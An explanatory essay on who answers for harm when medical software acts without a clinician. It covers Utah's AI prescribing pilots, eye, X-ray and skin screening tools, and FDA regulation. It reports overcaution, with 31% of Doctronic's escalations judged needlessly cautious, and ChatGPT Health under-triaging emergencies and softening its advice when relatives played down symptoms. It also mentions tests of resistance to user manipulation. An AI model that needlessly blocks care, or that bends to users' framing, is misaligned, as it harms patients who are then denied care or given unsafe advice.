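# Accountability and patient dignity when automated systems make clinical decisions without a clinician

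## What does it mean for a machine to decide without a clinician?

Doctors have used software for decades, mostly for advice. In decision support, a program flags a drug interaction or a shadow on an X-ray, and a clinician decides what to do about it. An autonomous system's output becomes a clinical action, or a final finding such as "no disease", before any clinician has reviewed the case. Such software can now screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places with few radiologists, and in Utah a phone app is moving by stages towards prescribing acne cream on its own. When something goes wrong in medicine, people usually turn to the doctor in charge. Without one, it is less clear who answers for the mistake, and whether the patient still gets the respect due to a person, which philosophers and lawyers discuss as a question of dignity.

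Nolla Health, a New York company, opened its acne-prescribing app to adults in Utah on 5 October 2026 under a regulatory sandbox, in which a state suspends certain laws so that a company can test a product under agreed conditions. A patient pays about $5 a month and fills in a questionnaire that takes some 15 minutes, according to Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor*, then photographs their face. According to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, the software scores the severity of the acne from pictures at five angles and selects a drug from a restricted list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) puts the list at eight skin medicines, none of them pills. The prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the patient then checks in with the app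 every week. The company's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that people who are not getting results "get bumped up to one of our clinicians".

Utah's terms require the software to block certain patients or hand them to a clinician, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These patients include anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale, and anyone with a known reason not to take the drug. Handing a case to a clinician is called escalation, and the rules that require it are called "hard stops".

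No physician takes part in that sequence unless the case is escalated or the patient asks for a doctor. At launch, however, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. They switch to reviewing prescriptions afterwards only if the results are good enough. The app therefore starts as decision support and becomes an autonomous system when physicians make that switch, even though the code, photographs and creams stay the same.

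### From advice to decision

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, divide diagnostic software into four levels, from least to most autonomous. The first is a passive tool, such as a database that returns only what a clinician looks up. The second is decision support, which offers a recommendation or a warning but leaves the interpretation and the responsibility with the clinician. The third is a semi-autonomous system, where staff may act on the output without a mandatory check, typically because the clinic is too busy or has nobody able to check it. At the fourth level, everyone treats the output as the final determination, and there is no step for human review.

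Their definition of an autonomous diagnostic agent covers the last two points on the line and has three conditions. The system analyses data about a particular patient without needing a clinician's input at the time. It produces something that people are meant to act on, such as a diagnosis or a decision about who needs care first. No human has to review that output before it leads to clinical action. The third condition matters most. The acne app meets the first two from its first day but meets the third only once physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance.

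If a system is autonomous when no clinician reviews its output, nobody can tell whether it is autonomous by examining the software without also looking at how the clinic uses it. This seems odd but right. Two hospitals could buy the same X-ray program, and if a radiologist at the first must confirm each reading while the second has no radiologist, only the second is running an autonomous system, though it may never have decided to. Brown and Yamoah allow for this when they write of review that is missing "by design or by default".

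The definition also does not account for the quality of the review. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that a clinician who receives advice from software must either take the time to form an independent opinion, in which case the software adds little, or accept the advice blindly. A system whose advice is accepted blindly is still formally decision support, but in practice it may be hard to distinguish from the acne app without its physicians.

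The definition should cover final findings as well as actions, because a negative result usually means no further testing. Brown and Yamoah describe tuberculosis software in Tanzania that classifies chest X-rays, in some cases with no trained reader on site. If the software wrongly flags a healthy person, that person goes on to further tests, which may well expose the mistake. But if it wrongly clears someone with active tuberculosis, that person goes home untreated and can infect others, with no later step at which a clinician might notice the error.

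A system that passes difficult cases to a doctor is autonomous only for the patients it keeps. But sorting the cases is itself a decision about each patient, and no clinician has checked that the cases it keeps were easy.

People who build and use these systems do not share a vocabulary for describing them. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025. The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" means, though it is the industry's current word for software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Developers used it for software that plans, breaks a problem into parts and uses other tools, while people closer to patients used it for the automation of a fixed workflow. A professor of medicine called it "kind of a buzzword",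 and one ethics fellow refused to apply it to most medical software because most of it does a single task.

Nearly all the participants said that AI systems in clinical care still needed a human overseer, and one rated current systems "0% autonomous". But the sample was small, American and drawn largely from universities and technology companies, and its consensus is hard to reconcile with the Tanzanian X-ray software. The study also came just before a run of official announcements that used the word "autonomous" freely. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented an earlier pilot, for repeat prescriptions, as a test of "autonomous AI". The department's AI office now answers the question of whether AI prescribes autonomously by saying that no pilot launches without direct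 human oversight. Both statements can be true if a pilot starts under review and later runs without it. Nolla describes its software as "designed to independently issue initial prescriptions" and its pilot as a complement to physicians.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that loose wording lets each group place responsibility elsewhere: developers call the product a mere tool, the organisations that deploy it point to the vendor's marketing, and clinicians carry the liability whether or not they follow the advice.

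### What a clinician brings besides the choice

A dermatologist who treats a patient for acne chooses the cream and also holds a medical licence. Utah ordinarily requires a licence to practise medicine, as KSL notes, and because the state can take it away, the dermatologist has something to lose. Software has no licence, so Nolla's prescriptions go out under the licence and provider number of a supervising physician. The company's chief executive has acknowledged, according to HealthDay, that the clinician's name will be on the prescription even though no person writes it.

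A program cannot owe a patient a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care of that particular patient, though a company or a supervising physician can. The duty has a moral counterpart in what Habli and colleagues describe as an implicit promise by clinicians and health organisations to use good judgement, be competent and provide healing. Patients also tend to believe that the clinician acts towards them with goodwill, which plays no part in how a program produces its output.

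A patient can also ask a clinician to explain a decision, and ask again if the first answer makes no sense. Doctors' explanations of their reasoning are surely sometimes incomplete, but they commit the doctor to reasons a colleague can check. Many AI systems, by contrast, are opaque even to their designers.

A clinician can also meet the patient face to face. This can comfort the patient, and the clinician may happen to notice something, such as a bruise or a hesitation before the answer about pregnancy. The acne app takes away less of this than it might seem to, because some of the loss came with remote medicine rather than AI. A doctor who prescribes online from photographs and a form does not meet the patient either.

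Clinicians keep records of what they saw and why they acted. Software may keep better records, since it can store every photograph, answer and score. Holland & Knight report that the prescription record in the Utah pilot identifies the prescriptions that the AI initiated, so pharmacists and regulators can find them. But a log of inputs and outputs still lacks a doctor's note about what worried them.

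Finally, when a clinician makes the decision, a patient has someone to complain about. Utah divides complaints about its pilots among several offices, so a patient with a burnt face first has to work out which kind of complaint to make. General concerns go to the Utah Office of AI Policy, complaints about a licensed practitioner's conduct to the Division of Professional Licensing, and complaints about deceptive business practices to the Division of Consumer Protection.

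Patients do not have to lose all of these things when the clinician is removed. Utah has tried to supply most of them through a supervising physician's licence, compulsory insurance or self-insurance, and a free video consultation with a doctor at any hour. But patients certainly lose the arrangement in which one identifiable person held them all.

### Four senses of accountability

"Accountability" covers several things that people seldom separate, because they usually occur together when a doctor errs. Suppose the acne app, operating without prior review, prescribes a cream to a pregnant woman whom its own rules exclude, and harm follows.

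- Answerability is the duty and ability to explain and justify a decision to the person it affected. The woman asks why the app did not stop, and somebody has to find out and tell her.
- Blame is a moral judgement that a person did wrong. An engineer knew that users misread the question about pregnancy and released the app anyway.
- Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The company, or its insurer, pays for her treatment.
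- Professional sanction is a penalty from the body that licenses a profession. The licensing authority suspends the supervising physician.

Any of these can occur without the others. Habli and colleagues point out that moral accountability can exist without legal liability, and the reverse. For example, an insurer may pay although nobody behaved badly, and a company may explain an error fully but owe nothing.

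The Utah agreements are designed to separate liability to patients from professional discipline. Patients keep their ordinary remedies for malpractice (a professional's failure to take the care the law requires), and companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. But the state has agreed not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against each company and some of its clinicians, so long as they stay within the agreement. A patient could therefore win compensation for an event that the licensing authority had agreed in advance not to punish.

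Brown and Yamoah write that accountability "usually follows the decision-maker", and that without a reviewing clinician it becomes unclear and leaves the patient with no recourse. That may be accurate for the screening programmes they studied, but it is too hasty as a general rule because it conflates the four senses of accountability. The Utah patient has somebody to sue, but that doesn't settle whether anybody deserves blame or could explain the software's score to her.

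### Faulty systems and systems that work as specified

The answer also depends on the kind of error. To leave the first stage of review, the acne app must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no hard stops. These two requirements correspond to two kinds of error, disagreements with the physicians and missed hard stops. If the app prescribes to a 16-year-old, it has done something its own specification forbids. The system is faulty, and people can look for the bug, bad update or skipped test.

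If physicians would have written five of 100 prescriptions differently, the app still passes. It is working as designed, and each of those five patients has received an output within limits the company proposed and the state approved. Not all five are necessarily errors, since the physician may be wrong or the difference may be trivial. Nolla reports that clinicians approve more than 97% of its software's choices and make only minor adjustments to the rest. Still, by setting the threshold below 100%, the company and the state accepted some wrong answers before the first patient enrolled.

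Diagnostic software shows the same thing with higher stakes. Brown and Yamoah cite an early validation of the tuberculosis program CAD4TB in Tanzania, published in 2014. It found an area under the curve of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means that, given one random patient with tuberculosis and one random person without it, the program gave the patient the higher score about 84 times in 100. Because the scores overlap this much, every cut-off misses some sick people or flags some healthy people, and most do both. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but sends more healthy people for tests they do not need. Whoever sets the cut-off chooses how many of each mistake to make, but not which patients are affected.

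A third example involves no accepted error rate. Habli and colleagues examine AI Clinician, an experimental decision-support system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reads 48 features from the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, for four hours at a time. Because some fluid losses never enter the record, the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who, as any clinician at the bedside could see, already has too much. It would be working as designed with the data it was given, but its specification would be incomplete. Habli and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete specification for a setting as changeable as intensive care. While the system only advises, the clinician makes up for what the specification leaves out by looking at the patient.

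A fault and an error within specification may feel the same to the person harmed, but they trace back to different people. A fault traces back to whoever built, tested or maintained the software. An error within specification traces further back, to the people who chose the threshold, decided what data the system would receive and judged the result good enough to use. They may have done all of this carefully and in good faith.

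An overall threshold can also hide which patients bear the accepted errors. Habli and colleagues warn that biased training data could make diagnosis less safe for some minorities. Suppose the acne app agreed with physicians 98% of the time for 90% of patients, but only 68% of the time for the other 10%, whose skin type was rare in its training data. Its overall agreement would be 95%, so it would still meet the threshold.

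## Where do machines already decide alone, and how well?

Software has worked without a clinician for longer in eye screening than in any other area of medicine. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye (diabetic retinopathy), and patients who learn of it early can usually keep their sight. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks for the condition in photographs that staff take during an ordinary visit to a family doctor. If the software finds more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Patients whose photographs are too poor to grade also go to a specialist, and the rest return for another screening in a year.

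In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI it had allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the result. The agency relied on a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues of 900 patients in primary-care offices. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a later paper on training such software, reports that IDx-DR caught 87.2% of the patients with more than mild diabetic retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest (its specificity). It could grade the retinal photographs of 96.1% of patients.

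Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with usable photographs, and 200 of them have the disease. At those rates, the software would refer about 174 of the 200 and miss the other 26. It would also refer about 74 healthy people for an unnecessary examination. About 752 patients would be told they were clear, and roughly one in 29 of them would have the disease. Retinopathy usually develops slowly and patients are due back in a year, so missing a case is less dangerous than missing a case of tuberculosis, provided the patient comes back.

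A rival system, EyeArt, had higher sensitivity. When Heydon and colleagues tested it on 30,405 screening episodes from the English national programme, it caught 95.7% of the cases that needed referral. But the two studies used different patients and different definitions of disease, and high sensitivity means little without knowing how many healthy people the software also flagged.

### Getting the exam done

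An autonomous system can detect disease only in patients who have the exam. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a children's diabetes centre. Of these, 81 received the autonomous eye exam on the spot, and the other 83 received a referral to an eye-care provider and scripted education. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the second.

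The 100% is less remarkable because the first group was already in the building where the exam took place. Taking photographs there and having a specialist read them the next day might have worked nearly as well. The trial is good evidence that convenience matters, but weaker evidence that a machine has to read the photographs.

The software reported an abnormal result for 25 of the 81 young people, and 16 of those 25 (64%) went on to see an eye-care provider, against 22% in the comparison group. Being told that something is wrong seems to prompt people to make an appointment more than being told that check-ups are important. Nine young people with an abnormal result still did not complete the follow-up.

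A trial in Rwanda came closer to testing the effect of a fast answer. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, describes the trial, which screened 827 people with diabetes and randomised the 275 whom the software marked for referral. Of those who learned the result immediately, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade the photographs. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The benefit probably came from speed, but only software can give a result that fast where nobody on site can grade the photographs.

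*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that systems that decide without a clinician lose the continual feedback a clinician would provide. None of the percentages above measure this loss. If no clinician looks again at the patients the software clears, nobody learns which of them it should have referred.

### X-rays, moles and a transplant drug

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray on its own only if it detects no abnormality, and leaves all others to a radiologist. It gained European certification in 2022. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the hospitals' original reports had picked up 72.3%. That gap may overstate the software's advantage, since a busy radiologist can reasonably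 leave a trivial finding out of a report.

Because ChestLink is this cautious, it clears few X-rays. It cleared 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. It missed only 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but it cleared only about 130 in total, so roughly one in 13 of those it called normal was abnormal. For a patient whose X-ray was cleared, that rate matters more than the 99.1% of abnormal X-rays the system caught. One of the ten missed X-rays showed something the researchers classed as critical.

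DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, does a similar job for moles and other skin lesions in the National Health Service (NHS). Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a phone. Patients whose lesions the software classifies as harmless can go home without a dermatologist's opinion, and the rest are referred to a dermatologist. *Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma in Images of Skin Lesions* (Phillips et al., 2019) tested an early version on 514 patients. With iPhone photographs and a cut-off that caught 95% of melanomas, the software correctly cleared 78% of the other lesions. It did somewhat worse with two other cameras, which is a problem because the product depends on the equipment each clinic owns.

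NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use, recommended DERM with conditions in 2025. The NHS may use it for three years, for adults whom a doctor has urgently referred for suspected skin cancer, while the company and the hospitals collect more evidence. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve the number of these patients who need to see a dermatologist, but found little evidence on how well it works for people with black or brown skin.

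The patients in a 2025 trial of another system, daGOAT, were much sicker. After a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's body. This is called graft-versus-host disease, and severe cases can be fatal. *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation* (2022) describes how daGOAT estimates a patient's risk of a severe case over the next 14 days. The score starts with a fixed part based on what doctors knew around the time of the transplant. The model then adds an amount for each measurement from the past 14 days. That amount depends on the day as well as the value, so the same blood result can raise the score more in one week than in another.

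In the 2025 trial, daGOAT prescribed a preventive drug, and physicians could veto it. Whether the system decided alone depends on what the physicians did before the first dose. If they examined every case, it was decision support, though an unusual form because doing nothing counted as agreement. If they stepped in only when something looked odd, it was close to autonomous.

### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

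In Utah's first medical pilot, which began in January 2026, patients use software from the company Doctronic to request renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the software must verify the medication, ask about new side effects, check for interactions and allergies, and assess whether the drug still works. It can then authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. It must escalate any case that is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside its guidelines, and the patient or pharmacist can always ask for a physician.

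*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 drugs, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. The state has since told its medical board that it took one drug off the list, which probably explains the difference. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs as a precaution but hopes to add some later.

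Physicians review the software's first decisions before anything reaches a pharmacy, but accounts differ on how long this lasts. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes a review of the first 250 patients, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second version is much stricter, because under the first the software could start renewing a rarely used drug alone before a physician had checked any of its decisions about that drug.

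Reaching that number is not enough to end the first phase, because the state also wants to see consistent safety. In the second phase, a clinician checks each renewal soon after the software issues it, and in the third, clinicians check a random sample.

#### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic's best-known statistic is that its treatment plans agreed with those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. The figure appears in the company's proposal, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations, and the company's two founders are among the study's authors.

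None of the 500 urgent-care cases tested the pilot's task of renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care patient arrives with a new complaint and wants to know what it is and what to do. A patient renewing a blood-pressure drug already has a diagnosis and a treatment, and the hard part is noticing that something has changed, such as a new side effect, a second drug from another doctor or a dose that no longer works. A system could be excellent at assessing new complaints and still be mediocre at noticing these changes.

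The figure also measures agreement with a clinician, not whether the patient got better. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the 500 cases, so about 95 patients got a different leading diagnosis. Yet the treatment plans failed to align in only about four cases, so in at least 91 the plans matched although the diagnoses did not. This may be harmless, since many minor infections are treated with the same rest and fluids, but it suggests that aligning on a plan was a fairly easy test to pass. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred Doctronic's in 36.1% of those cases.

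#### The medical board objects

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, although the company and the state had signed it the previous October. They also argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

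The state refused the next day. Its officials said that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the ordinary standard of care. They added that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The first point was true, but it did little to address the board's concern about what would happen once physicians stopped approving renewals.

Doctronic had already given a better reply in its proposal, which was that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, the board was comparing the software with an ideal renewal that many patients never get. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered a related question, whether the software should need access to a patient's existing health record. The office compared the benefits of access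 with how much information clinicians usually have when they renew a drug. It has since listed better use of health records among its improvements to the pilot.

#### The first five months

In May the state also published results from the pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the rest. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

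For every 100 patients who asked for a renewal, the software would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that the first physician was not yet ready to approve and sent another eight or nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral takes time and may incur a fee. A mistaken renewal could leave someone on the wrong drug, although the state told its medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that most of the disagreements it analysed carried only mild risk.

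Fierce Healthcare also gives a higher figure of 97%. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all the recommended renewals. This method favors the software, because nobody sought a second opinion when the first physician approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Still, the second physician usually agreed with the software, and the state's slides report that clinicians agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other. This evidence suggests that some of the 9% disagreement in the first review is ordinary variation between doctors.

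The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent evaluation. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so none of these results come from the software working alone.

The results may not hold for the next version either. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians had found many of its escalations too cautious. A looser setting would spare some patients a needless review, but it would probably also let through more renewals that a physician would have questioned. The state's AI office has called the overcaution "appropriate and welcome" and is in no hurry to reduce it. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has warned more generally of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after a health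 system has accepted it and nobody examines the new version as closely as the old one.

A later Utah pilot has stricter terms. The company Legion will use AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, except antipsychotics, benzodiazepines and controlled substances. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its decisions on the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. After that, they check a random sample each month. The software must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, a severe side effect or pregnancy. Doctronic's 91% on first review would be well below Legion's threshold and also below the 95% that Utah requires for acne cream.

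### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla's acne app goes further than the renewal pilots because it prescribes drugs that no clinician has ever prescribed to the patient. But its drugs, eight creams and gels, are milder than those the pilots renew.

The pilot has three stages. In the first, two physicians approve each prescription in advance for 100 patients. In the second, the software sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacist, and physicians check them all afterwards. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and KSL put the second stage at 500 patients, while Entrepreneur's *Utah's Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions* and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* put it at 400. Most likely the stage ends with the 500th patient overall, which would leave 400 after the first 100.

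Reports also differ on how often physicians review prescriptions in the final stage. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly review of a sample, while Entrepreneur describes a monthly review of at least 10% of prescriptions. Holland & Knight's summary of the state agreement also gives a minimum of 10% of cases. Under either schedule, physicians may never review up to 90% of the prescriptions the app writes in this stage.

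To advance to the next stage, the app must reach the 95% agreement with physicians described earlier and miss no hard stops. The company must also report any harm to a patient within 24 hours. Otherwise, the evidence on how well the app works comes from the company. Nolla reports high agreement with clinicians, and its chief medical adviser told KSL that it had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. Neither claim shows how many patients' skin improved or how many had a bad reaction.

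A mistake with one of these creams will usually mean a few weeks of irritated skin or of acne that does not clear. The app saves money for people without good insurance. According to Entrepreneur, the medicine costs about $50 a month on top of the app's subscription, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, still objects, saying that AI tools "shouldn't autonomously be trying to practice medicine". The company's plans would increase the risks. Its medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and it is exploring birth control, where missing a history of blood clots could be far more serious than a rash.

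The pilot is due to end on 5 October 2027. Utah announced two other pilots alongside it, and neither had begun by early October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, starting with about 148 lower-risk drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It will check each request against pharmacy records and screen the patient for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to diagnose pelvic-floor problems such as incontinence in women, and then draft home exercise plans. Physical therapists will review the plans in the first phase.

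More may follow, since the state has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. The state's AI office also published a draft law on clinical AI on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

### Chatbots that tell people whether to seek care

Many more people get medical advice from a general chatbot than from any of these systems. A chatbot does not prescribe, and its makers usually describe its answers as information. But someone who describes a symptom and reads that it can wait until tomorrow may well stay at home. The answer then has the same effect as a final finding, and no clinician knows about it. The Utah software can pass a case to a doctor, but a chatbot can only tell the user to see one.

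Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's background or whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. In the cases that doctors had judged to be emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time.

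The chatbot did well on emergencies that most people would recognise, such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. Its failures included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and breathing problems that were about to become critical. In such cases it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. This pattern is bad because people with obvious emergencies need a chatbot's advice least. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to become less urgent when a friend or relative made light of the symptoms.

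The researchers chose hard cases, and the product could not get answers to follow-up questions from a written case as it could from a patient, so 52% is not the share of real emergencies that it gets wrong. The figure also covers only one product in early 2026. The models behind consumer chatbots change every few months, and the current version could do much better or fail on different cases.

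## Who may authorise a machine to treat patients, and who can stop it?

In July 2026 the FDA told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. So neither ChatGPT Health's advice on whether to seek care nor Doctronic's prescription renewals had federal approval, though Doctronic had an agreement with a state.

American law splits the regulation of medicine in two. States license practitioners and can discipline them through medical boards. The federal government, through the FDA, decides which drugs and devices companies may sell. For most of the last century, it was easy to tell a device from a practitioner. IDx-DR was clearly a device, since it reads photographs and reports a result. Software that writes prescriptions is harder to classify because it is a product, which suggests the FDA should regulate it, but it does work that state law reserves for licensed people.

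AP reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees Utah's renewal pilot. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, said its members were essentially told "no, you don't have a say in it". The FDA has not intervened.

### Is a state's permission enough?

Two law professors, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, and a cancer doctor, Ravi Parikh, examined the Utah pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A state can agree not to enforce its own laws, but Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that this does not automatically make an unproven medical technology legal under federal law.

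One federal question is whether Doctronic's software is a medical device. The journal article concludes that it "should probably be considered a device", in a passage that the campaign group Public Citizen quotes. If it is a device, the company would normally need the FDA's authorisation before offering it to patients, even in a pilot.

Congress exempted some software from the medical device rules in 2016. The exemption covers software that makes recommendations to a health professional, provided the professional can review the basis for each one and need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA loosened its decision support guidance, which explains the exemption, in January 2026. It now tolerates some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation, where it previously expected a list of options. The exemption still doesn't help an autonomous system, because no professional reviews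 its recommendations, so a company that removes the clinician loses its best argument for avoiding FDA review.

The other problem is that federal law requires a prescriber who is a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise each refill. Gerke says in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that the plain meaning of those words is a licensed human. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, the article also discusses whether AI prescribing could breach federal rules on misbranding. Dispensing a prescription drug without a valid prescription counts as misbranding, so pharmacies have reason to worry too.

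Doctronic's executives consider their AI to be part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the AP whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Oskowitz, the co-founder, said they try "not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

The company's position is stronger than that answer suggests, because the federal phrase is "licensed by law" and state law licenses practitioners. If Utah passed a statute making software a licensed prescriber, Gerke's reading would be harder to defend, although the device question would remain. Utah has not done this, and Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) points out that the state's agreements neither license the AI nor waive federal law.

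Doctronic could argue instead that its physicians are the prescribers. That is plausible while they approve every renewal, but much less so in the later phases.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). The state would have to authorise the software to prescribe the drug, and the FDA would have to authorise the software as a device. The bill is therefore stricter than Utah's arrangement, which does not require FDA authorisation, and Doctronic would not qualify under the bill today.

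Until Congress acts, the decision rests largely with the FDA, because private citizens cannot sue to enforce the federal drug and device law. According to the journal article, "nothing will happen" if the agency does not act against Doctronic. This is slightly too strong, since Utah could end the pilot, as its medical board asked it to, although the state set up the pilot itself.

### Judging a device by its competence

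The FDA usually tests software by feeding it a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. This suits IDx-DR, which takes one kind of photograph and gives one of a few answers. It suits a chatbot less well, because people can type anything into it and it can reply with almost anything.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on another method in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content. The agency describes a "competency-based approach", which it says is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Examiners test a medical student on a range of skills rather than on every patient she might meet, and senior doctors then watch her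 work.

How much testing a device needs would depend on how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting alone, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower its rank. This would matter for consumer chatbots, whose makers rely heavily on that kind of wording. Nolla's acne app would rank high for independence once physicians stopped approving its prescriptions in advance, but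 low for the consequences of an error.

The tests themselves would begin away from patients, with up to ten kinds of benchmark. Some would check whether the software spots an emergency in time, and sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure too. Others would check whether it stays within its permitted task when a user tries to manipulate it, adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question. Clinical confirmation would follow, by one or more of five methods:

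- running the software on past patients' records;
- running it alongside real care with its output hidden from the people giving that care;
- having actors play patients;
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases;
- running a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The people who judge the answers would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. Doctronic's results so far would not meet that standard, because its own physicians judged the answers.

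The FDA also has to decide how well the software must perform. It suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". These two comparisons could give quite different results, as suggested by the dispute in Utah over whether to compare Doctronic with a careful renewal or a typical one.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that much of this is new. She argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also notes that the FDA has not explained how developers should write the design requirements that would determine the pass marks. Lenz seems right about the individual tests. A shared exam would be a bigger change, because reviewers could compare one company's score with another's. However, if the exam is public, a developer's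 training data may already contain the questions.

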